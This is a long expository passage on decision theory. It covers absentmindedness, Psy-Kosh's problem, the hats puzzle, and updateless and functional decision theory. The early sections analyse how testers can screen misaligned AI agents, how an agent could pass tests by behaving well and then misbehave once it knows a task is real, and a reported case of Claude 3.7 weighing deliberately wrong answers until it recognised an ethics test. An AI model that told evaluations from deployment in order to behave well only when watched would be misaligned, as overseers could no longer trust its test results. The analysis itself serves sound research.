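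The calculation assumes that the company recognises all insecure code. If some harmful acts look innocent to the tester, the agent can pass the tests without giving them up.

### Promises and memory

A tester who can commit to a rule in advance may not want to reject every misaligned agent. Suppose the agent gets a payoff of 3 from misbehaving in real use and −1 from behaving well, while the tester gets 3 from good behaviour and −1 from bad. The agent is willing to behave well up to 3/4 of the time to reach real use, and the tester benefits from using any agent that behaves well more than 1/4 of the time. So the tester announces a large number of tests and a pass mark just below 3/4. A misaligned agent then behaves well just often enough to pass, and the tester's average payoff from using it is nearly 3/4 × 3 − 1/4 × 1 = 2.

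This works only if the agent believes the tester will keep to the rule. A tester who expected a misaligned agent to behave this well would want to deploy it whatever the tests showed, and the agent would then have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that a tester who cannot commit gets at most the payoff they would get by identifying and rejecting every misaligned agent.

The agent does not always have to forget its tests. The tester could let it remember them but choose their number at random, so that the agent would usually be unsure whether its current task was real. This works as well as forgetting if the tester can commit to a plan in advance and runs enough tests. Without commitment it fails, at least if there is a maximum number of tests. An agent that has passed the maximum knows that its next task is real, so it will misbehave. A suspicious tester would foresee this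 and refuse to deploy the agent at that point. That makes the previous stage the last one, and the same argument applies to each earlier stage in turn, so the tests are worth nothing to the tester.

A tester may also fail to hide every clue about whether the agent is being tested. Chen and colleagues show that screening still works with partial clues if every clue the agent might see also appears in tests with some minimum probability. An agent that dislikes behaving well must sometimes misbehave after at least one clue, since otherwise it would gain nothing from real use. In a long enough series of tests, that clue will appear often enough for the tester to catch the agent.

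The guarantee can fail if the agent may learn for certain that its task is real. If the agent gains R by misbehaving and loses 1 by behaving well, a chance of more than 1/(R + 1) of learning this in real use is enough to undermine screening. Above that limit, which is one in four when R = 3, a series of tests reveals nothing about a misaligned agent, no matter how long it is.

### Paying to simulate another player

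*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) treats simulation as a move that one player can buy. In its main example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble gains $150,000 and she loses $100,000. Bobble would gain more by defecting if Alice trusted it, so she declines and neither gains anything.

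Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the assistant's code and learn what it will do. If she always paid, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would want to save the fee. If she never paid, Bobble would defect. In one equilibrium, she simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts the assistant without simulating with probability 1/6, which makes defecting worth 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 to Bobble, the same as cooperating. Bobble defects with probability 7%, so simulating saves Alice an average of 7% × $100,000 = $7,000, which equals the fee. Alice's expected gain is $16,250 and Bobble's is $25,000. Walking away without simulating remains an equilibrium.

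If the fee falls, Bobble defects less often, but Alice does not simulate more often, because her 5/6 probability depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, a low simulation fee generally creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had without simulation.

Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people can found a company together, and one of them will keep their share of the profits in an account with a secret password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, they would steal the money. The first person would foresee this and refuse to found the company, leaving both worse off.

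In this model, a simulation shows the exact act that will follow, including the result of any random choice, but in the testing trees the agent makes a fresh draw at each node. With fresh draws, a single simulation would protect Alice poorly. Suppose she always simulates and trusts the assistant whenever it cooperates in the simulation. If it cooperates with probability q each time, Bobble expects q × (25q + 150(1 − q)) thousand dollars, the same formula as for one test. The maximum is $45,000, at q = 0.6, where Alice loses an average of $15,000, not counting the fee.

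### Players who watch themselves

Two players can also use simulation to build trust in each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier twins example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Showing the players one simulation of their game before they act does not help. Players who have watched a simulation know that they are real, so they defect.

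*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* proposes a device that lets simulated players watch simulations too. With probability p, the device simulates the whole situation, including itself. Otherwise it runs no simulation. The simulated device also simulates with probability p, so simulations may be nested several levels deep. At the innermost level, the players act without having seen a simulation. The players one level up watch them and then act, and so on up to the real players. Only the real players' actions determine the payoffs, and the simulated players care only about the real outcome.

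The innermost players act first, so the chain works like a repeated game in which nobody knows which round is the last. The real players see exactly k simulations with probability p^k × (1 − p). In an infinitely repeated game where each round has p times the weight of the one before, round k + 1 has that same share of the total weight. A pair of strategies that specify what to do after each history therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

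Suppose both players use a strategy known as grim trigger, which means that they cooperate unless they have seen a defection in any simulation. A player who has seen only cooperation is real with probability 1 − p. Cooperating leads to a payoff of 3 whether the player is real or not. Defecting gives 5 if the player is real. If the player is in a simulation, the players above will see the defection and defect as well, so the real outcome will be 2. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if

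5(1 − p) + 2p ≤ 3, which means p ≥ 2/3.

At p = 2/3, the device runs an average of two simulations. A player who has seen a defection expects the other player to defect, so the threat to defect in return is credible.

Repeated games have many equilibria. By the folk theorem, if later rounds matter enough, every achievable combination of payoffs can arise in some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. The equivalence extends this result to joint simulation when p is close enough to 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it covers all achievable payoffs above 2 for both players. Some of these are unfair. For example, one player could insist on defecting against a cooperative partner whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* argues that joint simulation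 would probably not make outcomes worse in practice, because the players would have to agree to use the device and would do so only if they all expected to gain.

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also requires no known limit on the number of simulations. If the device can run at most five, players who see five know they are real, so they defect. Players who see four then have nothing to gain by cooperating, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the innermost players.

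### Why the belief rules agree here

A chain of simulations contains many instances of the same player, but the player is absentminded only while waiting for the device. By the time a player acts, they have seen how many simulations lie below them, and only one instance of that player in any chain has seen that number. No path therefore passes through the same information set twice at the points where the players act, so the repeated instances give thirders and halvers no reason to disagree there.

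Generalised thirding and generalised double halving therefore both give probability p^n × (1 − p) to there being n levels above. A player in a repeated game that continues with probability p would assign the same probability to n further rounds. CDT and EDT also agree, as long as an evidential player assumes that a deviation covers only one information set. Cooperation works here because other players may see a defection and respond to it, whether or not one-boxing is rational in Newcomb's problem.

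Generalised single halving gives a different answer, as it did for the game of one or two rounds. At p = 2/3, a single halver who has seen no simulations would be about 61% confident of being real, instead of 1/3. Defecting would seem to be worth about 3.8, so this player would defect.

The dispute between thirders and halvers would return if the players had to consent to each simulation before the device ran it, because they would then choose without knowing their position in the chain.

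### Programs that run each other

The joint device needs someone to operate it, but players can get a similar effect by submitting programs that read and run each other's code. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such programs in 2004. His proof uses programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so two versions that differ in a trivial detail defect against each other.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on a less fragile program that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. This program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its action. When two of these programs play each other, they simulate each other until one cooperates outright, so both end up cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a program that always defects gets an average of 5ε + 2(1 − ε)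 against this one, so defecting brings no gain if ε is at most 1/3. Since the chance of a further simulation is 1 − ε, this is the same threshold as for the joint device.

With three players, each program would have to run two others, each of which would run two more, and the process might never end. If each program runs only one opponent, chosen at random, it may not have enough information to determine whom to punish. If player 2 defects, for example, the program cannot determine whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

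Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds they simulate. Each program simulates how every program, including itself, would act in earlier rounds, and responds to the whole history. This produces a folk theorem for any number of players. Without shared random numbers, simulation can still support many cooperative outcomes, but Cooper and colleagues prove that it cannot support all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

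### Whether a simulation can pass for reality

This works only if agents in a simulation cannot tell that they are in one. This ignorance would be impossible in principle if an agent could infer from its own conscious experience that it is real, as in the objection to Neal's argument. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* replies that an AI agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, and a simulator can supply the same bits. Even if some future conscious AI could tell the difference, many simpler agents cannot.

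An AI agent may understand how the world works and know that someone is running simulations of the agent, without knowing which instance it is. The question of whether humans live in a simulation is different, because a person who learned they were in a simulation would have to revise their whole picture of the world.

Whether a simulation can be made indistinguishable from reality in practice depends on how much contact with the world the task requires. Suppose Alice and Bob each want to give money to a charity if the other does too. Each sends a program to Cecile, whom they both trust. Each program receives a list of the donations made in the simulations nested below it and returns a donation of up to $100,000. Cecile runs the joint simulation and pays what the outermost programs return. If her computer has no security flaws, neither program can determine which run is real, because the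 list is all it receives. But if the programs had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to simulate the banks' systems convincingly.

AI models in general use are harder to keep uncertain about whether they are being tested. Kovařík and colleagues reported in 2025 that some had correctly recognised that they were under evaluation. In one case, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers on purpose, then noted that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and answered correctly. Scores on benchmarks for this awareness were well above zero but not impressive, and Kovařík and colleagues expected them to rise. Newer models have since replaced these, so the reports are better evidence that the assumption can fail than of how often it fails now.

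A model that notices some tests will still be uncertain whether a task is real if it also mistakes some real tasks for tests, or sees nothing unusual in either. The screening argument can then still apply. A model that can be sure a task is real is a more serious problem for a tester. More capable AI will help testers build realistic simulations, but it will also be better at telling them from reality. Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question which ability will grow faster.

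## Several agents in the same situation

Separate people can also form a single player with imperfect recall, as in Isbell's organisation, whose members act separately for a common goal. Piccione and Rubinstein note that the members' instructions together are equivalent to a strategy.

### Teams as single players

Game theorists treat teams the same way. In an example from Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), someone rolls a die with results 0, 1 and 2, and then Alice and Bob each choose a side of a coin. They win if their sides match after an even result or differ after an odd one. If neither sees the die, they can win two times in three by both choosing heads. In another version, Alice learns whether the result was 2, and Bob sees Alice's coin but not the die. Seen as one player, the team knows something about the die at its first move that it no longer knows at its second. Alice's extra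 information doesn't help, because neither player can tell 0 from 1, so they act the same way after both results and win after exactly one.

The members must have the same payoffs. Otherwise, a single payoff at the end of each path is not enough, as with the selfish twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also need to agree on a plan beforehand, or they may settle on an inferior combination of choices that no member can improve by changing only their own choices. They must not communicate during the game, because a message would let a member tell apart nodes in the same information set.

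The plan can include a shared coin toss. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, study contests between two teams, such as bridge. Teammates use a mixed strategy if they coordinate their random choices before the game, and a behavioural strategy if each randomises independently. The difference matters when there is an opponent. Suppose Alice and Bob win only if they choose the same side and an opponent fails to guess it. If they both follow one coin tossed beforehand, they win half the time. If each tosses a separate coin, they win only a quarter of the time, and biasing the coins would not help.

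Carminati and colleagues assume that players always know how many moves have come before, which rules out absentmindedness but suits games like bridge. *Distributed games* (1999) considers a less restrictive setting, in which a player acts through agents at several locations and may not remember where it has already acted or what it did there. Players can choose how much to remember as part of their strategy.

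### When chance picks the deciders

A harder case arises when members of a team do not know how many of them face the same decision. Psy-Kosh's problem, named after a forum user, is the best-known example. In the version given in the forum post *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, ten people want a charity to receive as much money as possible. They go into separate rooms, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. After heads, one of them, picked at random, becomes a decider. After tails, nine of them do. The experimenter tells each person whether they are a decider, but nothing about the others. Each decider then says yes or no, which determines the donation:

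| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yes | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say no | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten make a plan beforehand, saying yes is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550, and saying no is worth $700. Randomising makes things worse because nine deciders would rarely agree. If each says yes with probability p, the expected donation is

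U(p) = ½[100p + 700(1 − p)] + ½[1000p⁹ + 700(1 − p)⁹],

which falls from $700 at p = 0 to about $160 at p = 0.71, then rises to $550 at p = 1. So they should all plan to say no.

Suppose that one of them, Ann, learns that she is a decider. Her chance of being one was 9/10 after tails and 1/10 after heads, so she should be 90% confident of tails. Given that confidence, the expected donation is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910 if all deciders say yes, compared with $700 if they all say no. Every decider can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, they say yes whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the average donation falls to $550.

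Ann's 90% is correct. One reply to the post imagines an outsider who opens one of the ten doors at random and then decides for the whole group. If the outsider finds a decider, they should say yes, which is worth $910. Otherwise, they should be 90% confident of heads and say no, because yes is then worth only $190. This policy averages $805, so the evidence is useful. It would be useless if a host who knew the result always opened a decider's door.

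Ann has the same evidence as the outsider, but the group cannot use it in the same way. If everyone follows the rule of saying yes when chosen, the others also say yes when they are deciders and Ann is not. The rule is worth $910 on average when Ann is a decider and $190 when she is not. Each case occurs half the time, so the plan is worth $550 before the coin toss.

### Counting the nine deciders twice

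Ann gives tails nine times the weight of heads because there are nine deciders after tails. She then credits her own answer with the full $1,000, which all nine produce together. She should not count the nine deciders in both the probability and the payoff. If each decider claims only an equal share of the donation, yes is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and no is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. Both figures are a fifth of the original $550 and $700, so the planned answer, no, is still better.

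Another reply gets these figures by changing the rules so that each decider receives a share of the money to pass on. If each decider's answer also affected only their own share, a causal decider who was 90% confident of tails would say no whatever the others did. This would be one of Conitzer's additive games, in which a causal thirder always maximises the ex ante expected payoff.

In the actual problem, a causal decider has to consider what the others will do. Let P be the probability that the other eight, if there are any, all say yes, and Q the probability that they all say no. Yes is then worth 10 + 900P dollars and no is worth 70 + 630Q. (The reply that sets out this calculation has 700Q, but the $700 donation must also be multiplied by the 90% probability of tails.) The table compares this with the other pairings. If the ten people count as one player with one information set, the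 probability of tails under generalised double halving (GDH) is ½, because someone is a decider on every path.

| Pairing | Probability of tails | Value of yes | Value of no | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with GT, others say no | 0.9 | $10 | $700 | no |
| CDT with GT, others say yes | 0.9 | $910 | $70 | yes |
| CDT with GDH, others say no | 0.5 | $50 | $700 | no |
| CDT with GDH, others say yes | 0.5 | $550 | $350 | yes |
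| EDT with GDH | 0.5 | $550 | $700 | no |
| EDT with GT | 0.9 | $910 | $700 | yes |

Causal deciders will keep to the plan of saying no, but they would also keep to a plan of saying yes. Coordination is worth so much here that it can be right to ignore private information. One reply compares this to meeting a friend at a pizzeria. If you notice a better-looking pizzeria two blocks away, you should still go where your friend expects you.

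EDT with GDH gives the right answer, but it is hard to see why Ann should accept a probability of ½. A halver can say that Sleeping Beauty was certain to wake, but Ann could easily have learned that she was not a decider. If each person has a separate information set, no path visits Ann's more than once, so GDH also gives 90%. An evidential decider who treats her answer as evidence of what the others will say then calculates $910 and says yes. The same problem arises in Conitzer's example of the white and black rooms, where the agent can tell the nodes apart but expects to act alike at all of them. To avoid it, Ann must either hold the other people's answers fixed, as CDT does, or decide as if the group had learned nothing.

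### Three hats

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010) analysed a bet with a similar structure in *The puzzle of the hats*. Three players put on hats in the dark, and each hat is equally likely to be black or white. The probability that the hats are not all the same colour is ¾, so the group is willing to pay a bookmaker $3 for a bet that pays $4 if the colours differ. When the light goes on, each player sees the other two hats but not their own. At least one player sees two matching hats, and for that player the probability that the colours differ is only ½. The bookmaker then offers to buy the same bet for $2. If someone sells it, the bookmaker makes $1 whatever the colours are.

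Bovens and Rabinowicz show that a rational player would refuse to sell, although this looks like a Dutch book against people who share a goal and trust one another to be rational. Suppose all three plan to volunteer if they see two matching hats, and Alice sees two. If her hat matches as well, the other two will also volunteer, so the group wins $2 whether or not she volunteers. If her hat is different, she is the only volunteer, so her choice makes the group lose $2.

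A player's degree of belief is therefore a poor guide to which bets they should accept. If the bookmaker picks one volunteer at random, Alice is certain to sell the bet when her hat differs from the other two, but has only a 1/3 chance of selling it when all three match. Given that she sells it, the probability that the hats are not all the same is again ¾. The random pick cancels the extra weight the matching case gets from having three volunteers, just as dividing the donation did for the nine deciders.

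In a second version, the bookmaker offers $2.67 instead of $2. Selling would still guarantee the bookmaker a profit of 33 cents, but having everyone always refuse is no longer best. If nobody else will volunteer, Alice can gain the group an average of 67 cents by volunteering. The table shows the average result of this second bet, judged before the light goes on.

| Who volunteers on seeing two matching hats | Average result for the group |
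|---|---|
| All three, always | −$0.33 |
| Each player with probability 29% | +$0.14 |
| Only one player, chosen in advance | +$0.33 |

Players who cannot agree in advance on who should volunteer do best with the 29% rule. Bovens and Rabinowicz derive it by assuming that Alice holds the other players' behaviour fixed, as CDT does, and believes the hats all match with probability ½. An evidential player with the same belief would volunteer about 59% of the time, and if all three players did so, the group would make only 3 cents on average.

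In *A Dutch book for group decision-making?* (2009), Rabinowicz and Bovens argue that the first offer fails even if each player cares only about their own winnings, because such a player would not volunteer to sell. They compare the problem to the tragedy of the commons.

They also see a parallel with voting. An expedition must decide by majority vote whether okapis live in a forest, and government money for a study depends on the result. Okapis are hard to find but easy to recognise, so a sighting is strong evidence that they live there, while seeing nothing is only weak evidence that they don't. A member's vote matters only if the others are evenly split, so many of them must have voted yes. If those votes were sincere, okapis are very probably there, and even a member who saw nothing should vote yes. But if everyone reasons this way, the vote will be yes even when nobody has seen an okapi.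 As with the hats, the solution is to vote yes with a certain probability after seeing nothing. The expedition could also require fewer yes votes, so that members could vote according to what they had seen.

### Aims instead of probabilities

Philosophers call a problem anthropic if it involves reasoning from the fact of one's own existence. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017), a later version of the 2011 paper, explains how to solve such problems without self-locating probabilities. To decide, Beauty needs only her aims, the probability an outsider would assign to each result of the coin toss, and the knowledge that her copies will decide as she does.

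The theory's solution to Sleeping Beauty depends on three principles. First, an agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless its later self will have forgotten the commitment or will want something else. Second, the history of a problem makes no difference if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same. Third, two problems have the same answer if the agents' decisions are linked in the same way and the linked decisions have the same value for each agent. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist could object to the third principle because it seems to assume EDT, but he needs it only for selfish agents.

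In this version of the earlier example, the ticket still pays 1 on tails, but a machine creates the buyers, one after heads and two after tails. The two possible people are Beauty and Snow White, and each is equally likely to be the one created after heads. The table shows the value to Beauty if everyone created buys a ticket at price x. The limits for total and average welfare are the same as before, but there are now two kinds of selfishness.

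| What Beauty cares about | Heads, only Beauty (¼) | Heads, only Snow White (¼) | Tails, both (½) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Average welfare | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Herself, as a physical individual | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Herself, as a psychological type | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

An agent that serves a single cause and ignores everyone's welfare, including its own, will also pay up to 2/3 for a ticket, because its cause profits from both tickets if the coin lands tails. According to Armstrong, none of these prices determines what an agent should believe.

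The last two rows are the least convincing. Beauty is selfish in both, but in the last row she also counts whoever exists after heads as herself. The limits in these rows are also those for selfish thirders and halvers, so under the theory, their dispute becomes one about what counts as the same person. Armstrong accepts that selfishness is harder to define than altruism and doubts that it is a stable concept.

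If Beauty cares about average welfare, the most she will pay also depends on whom she counts in the average. Counting one bystander who exists whichever way the coin lands raises her limit from 1/2 to 4/7, and with many such bystanders it approaches 2/3. Self-sampling has a similar problem, because its probabilities change with the choice of reference class.

The answer to Psy-Kosh's problem also depends on the deciders' aims. If each decider keeps the money, nine people receive $1,000 each after tails when all say yes. Before the coin toss, a plan of saying yes is worth ½ × 1/10 × $100 + ½ × 9/10 × $1,000 = $455 to each of the ten, and saying no is worth $350. The comparison of $910 with $700 is therefore correct in this version, and they should all say yes. The comparison is wrong in the original problem because the nine deciders together produce only one donation.

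To cover agents who are not identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on their joint decisions, such as "we will decide alike". A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. For example, two identical players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who believe that they will decide alike will both cooperate, so that linking is self-confirming. If they believe that they will decide differently, both will defect, so that linking is not. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent willing to do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking. The ten people in Psy-Kosh's problem would therefore compare $550 with $700 and say no.

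When agents differ, there may be several ways to link their decisions, and the agents may disagree about which is fairest. Armstrong leaves this bargaining problem open and makes only the practical claim that agents can gain by following the theory.

Armstrong also applies the theory to Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies vastly more observers than the other. A philosopher who accepts self-indication is nearly certain before the test that the universe is the larger one. Suppose the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger a trillion trillion. A philosopher who wants to maximise everyone's total winnings should bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. This no longer looks presumptuous, because if the bet is correct, all trillion trillion philosophers win it. Armstrong says that a selfish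 philosopher should bet at even odds, but this is right only for psychological selfishness. By the reasoning in the table, a physically selfish philosopher would accept the extreme odds too.

The doomsday argument uses self-sampling to conclude that humanity will probably die out soon, since we are more likely to be part of a small group than a large one. Armstrong shows how an agent could act as if it believed this without expecting extinction. Suppose an event that would save humanity and an unrelated event each have a probability of ½. If humanity survives, 1,000 billion people will ever live; if not, only 100 billion will. To an agent that cares about average welfare, a ticket that pays £1 if the unrelated event happens is worth 5.5 times as much as one that pays £1 if humanity is saved. The agent thinks both events are equally likely, but a pound raises the average more when there are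 fewer people.

### Deciders who might not have existed

The people in Psy-Kosh's problem exist whether or not they become deciders. Suppose instead that nobody exists beforehand, and a machine creates one person after heads and nine after tails. Each is told how the machine works and wants the charity to receive as much as possible. Their answers lead to the same donations as before, so saying yes still yields $550 on average and saying no yields $700.

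A commenter on *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* sees no difference between the two cases, arguing that people who make no decision do not exist for decision theory, so being told you are not the decider "is equivalent to dying". Another commenter there says the problem would be mathematically the same if a coin flip led to your being copied nine times. This is true of the value of each policy, which depends only on what the deciders do.

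Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion from the principle that a problem's history does not matter. Created people had no earlier self who could have made a plan, and neither did the person in the sailor's child problem, which Neal discussed. But suppose a drug made Beauty forget everything before Monday, and someone offered to sell those memories back to her while she was deciding. She should refuse, because nothing she could remember would be relevant to her decision. If so, it should also make no difference whether she had a past at all.

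The opposing view is that agents have no reason to follow a plan nobody ever made. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a forum post, argues that a sure loss judged in advance is irrelevant to an agent that was never in a position to judge in advance. Such an agent may still have reason to commit to later choices, but that depends on its beliefs when it commits. The post also argues that rules for self-locating belief are justified independently and need not be adjusted to suit a decision theory. On this view, a created person who is 90% confident of tails, and expects the others to give the same answer, can reasonably say yes.

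Someone who holds this view can reject Armstrong's principle, since it assumes that the missing past is irrelevant. But the created people all care only about the charity, and over many runs of the machine it would receive $150 less per run if they said yes. They have to explain why this loss does not matter to them.

The two cases also differ in what the deciders can believe. Ann could have found out that she was not a decider, so her 90% probability follows from ordinary conditional probability. A created person could never have observed that they did not exist, so they can be a halver for the same reasons as Sleeping Beauty. An evidential halver therefore has a better defence for saying no when the machine creates the deciders than when the experimenter picks them from ten existing people. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* is more sceptical of the whole method and argues that anthropic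 reasoning fails to connect with the selection effects that statisticians study.

For some aims, the value of a policy depends on whether the coin decides how many people exist or only how many get an offer. Suppose two people exist in any case, and the earlier ticket, which pays 1 on tails, is offered to one of them after heads and to both after tails. If they care about their average welfare, they should pay up to 2/3, because the person who gets no offer after heads halves the average loss. If the coin instead decides whether one or two people exist, the limit is 1/2, because only the buyer exists after heads and the average loss is the full price. Agents who care about total welfare should pay up to 2/3 in both cases.

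## Choosing a policy instead of an act

Armstrong's deciders ask what would happen if everyone in their position followed the same rule, so they do not need to know how likely they are to be any particular decider. An agent can use the same approach in any tree. It works out which policy has the highest expected utility at the root, then does what that policy prescribes at the node it has reached. The driver continues with probability 2/3, whatever the chance of being at the first exit. Several philosophers and computer scientists have defended versions of this view, but they differ on why an agent should follow the policy and on what the agent controls when it chooses one.

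### Plans and binding

The philosopher David Gauthier defended a view of this kind for plans that an agent has actually made. He argued in 1994 that a person should carry out a plan if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never made it. Suppose two farmers' crops ripen a week apart, and help with a harvest adds 3 to the recipient's payoff and takes 1 from the helper's. The farmer whose crop ripens first has received help after promising to return it. Breaking the promise would leave this farmer with 3 instead of 2, but a neighbour who expected that would never have helped. By Gauthier's criterion, the farmer should keep the promise, because 2 is more than the 0 they would have had without the plan. Someone whose threat has failed should not carry it out, because doing so would leave them worse off than if they had never made it.

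In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) considers agents who cannot hold themselves to a plan. The main example, Satan's Apple, comes from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on without end, all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she loses 10 if she takes infinitely many. No single piece determines whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she always gains by taking the next one. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get almost 1.

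Arntzenius and his co-authors blame this result on Eve's inability to bind herself, not on decision theory. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: a strange result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. A causal decision theorist could use this principle to defend CDT in Newcomb's problem. An agent able to bind itself before the forecast would commit to one-boxing and get the million, so CDT does badly only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle, arguing that it has the same faults as an earlier principle about agents who cannot randomise.

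If the principle is wrong, a good theory should also work for agents with no means of commitment. Meacham's paper describes one candidate, cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The agent finds the comprehensive strategy with the highest expected utility according to its initial beliefs, and does what that strategy prescribes for the present problem. Meacham defines a decision problem by the agent's current beliefs, its utilities and the available acts. These are the same at both of the driver's exits, so a comprehensive strategy has to treat the exits alike, as a policy does.

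### Working out the plan again at each exit

In a 2009 forum post, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asked why Aumann and colleagues, in their paper of the same title, did not simply tell the driver to remember the best plan, or work it out again, at each exit. That would avoid the drawbacks of their rule, which needs a probability of being at the first exit and can allow several policies, or none.

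Wei Dai's alternative is updateless decision theory (UDT). An updateless agent responds to an observation in the way that would have been best from its original standpoint, without first revising its probabilities. The post represents the driver's situation as a short program that calls the driver's decision procedure, S, up to twice, with separate random inputs, and determines the payoff from the results. S has access to this program, computes which way of responding to the inputs gives the highest average payoff, and so returns "Exit" for a third of the inputs. The agent controls the whole function S, and therefore the result of every call to it.

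One reader of the post explained that the driver has to choose a policy before calculating the probability of being at the first exit, because that probability depends on the policy. Wei Dai replied that UDT gives the right answer but is not very satisfying as an account of belief, because it never uses this probability.

UDT can disagree with both CDT and EDT when an observation rules out some of the paths. In counterfactual mugging, a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent learns that the coin landed tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. A CDT or EDT agent that is sure of tails expects to gain nothing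 by paying the $100, so it refuses.

The disagreement can disappear if the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent's response to tails. The agent then cannot tell whether it is seeing a real tails or is in the simulation that the predictor runs after heads. Its information set has one node on each path, each with probability ½. If it cares about the real agent's money, it will also pay under CDT.

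### One function in several places

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) proposes functional decision theory (FDT), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarised in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of the algorithm. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates because if its algorithm returned "defect", its twin's would too. Levinstein and Soares call this link between the outputs subjunctive dependence. It is logical rather than causal, like the link between two calculators working on the same sum.

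FDT's reason for one-boxing differs from that of a causal agent that thinks it may be a simulation. Cooper and colleagues explain that such a causal agent thinks it influences either the forecast or the real choice, but never both. If it assigns each a probability of ½, its expected gain from one-boxing is $499,500. An agent that follows FDT thinks it determines both, so its gain is $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000. This is twice as much because the path contains two choices. The FDT agent does not need to know how likely it is to be a simulation.

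Levinstein and Soares distinguish FDT from EDT with an example they call XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that her house has no termites, so she will pay if she follows EDT.

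As a policy, however, paying can only lose money. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. If her policy is to pay, the letter comes whenever there are no termites, and her average loss is 1% × $1,000,000 + 99% × $1,000 = $10,990. If she refuses, it is $10,000. Under FDT, she therefore refuses. She also refuses under CDT, because paying does not remove termites.

Levinstein and Soares acknowledge two gaps in the theory. It needs an account of what would follow if an algorithm returned an output that it logically cannot return, and a measure of how similar two algorithms must be for their outputs to vary together. These gaps matter for imperfect copies, such as Dorothea's indecisive twin, but not in a tree whose nodes all belong to exact copies, because there the information sets already determine which choices go together.

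### A plan that nobody made

In the bar, the driver made a real decision. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues that such decisions have rational authority over what we do later. We are still in rational control when we act on a past decision, and it does not physically force us to act. But a newly created copy or a simulated agent may never have decided anything before it has to act. Gauthier's rule does not clearly apply to it either, since it has no plan to carry out. A critic can therefore object, as with the people created by a machine, that the ex ante optimal policy has no authority because it is only a plan the agent would have made.

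One reply is that even the driver does not need the decision made in the bar. Wei Dai suggested that a driver who had forgotten the bar could use the road map and the payoffs to work out the same policy at the exit. A new copy with the same information can do this too. On this view, ex ante utility is a standard for comparing policies, and it applies even if nobody made an earlier promise. Armstrong's principle that a problem's history makes no difference leads to the same conclusion.

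In many of the cases so far, the objection makes no practical difference. If every path visits the agent's only information set, EDT with generalised double halving ranks policies as a planner would. The driver, Beauty and exact copies with a shared goal can therefore reach the best policy by reasoning from their present position, even if there was no planning stage.

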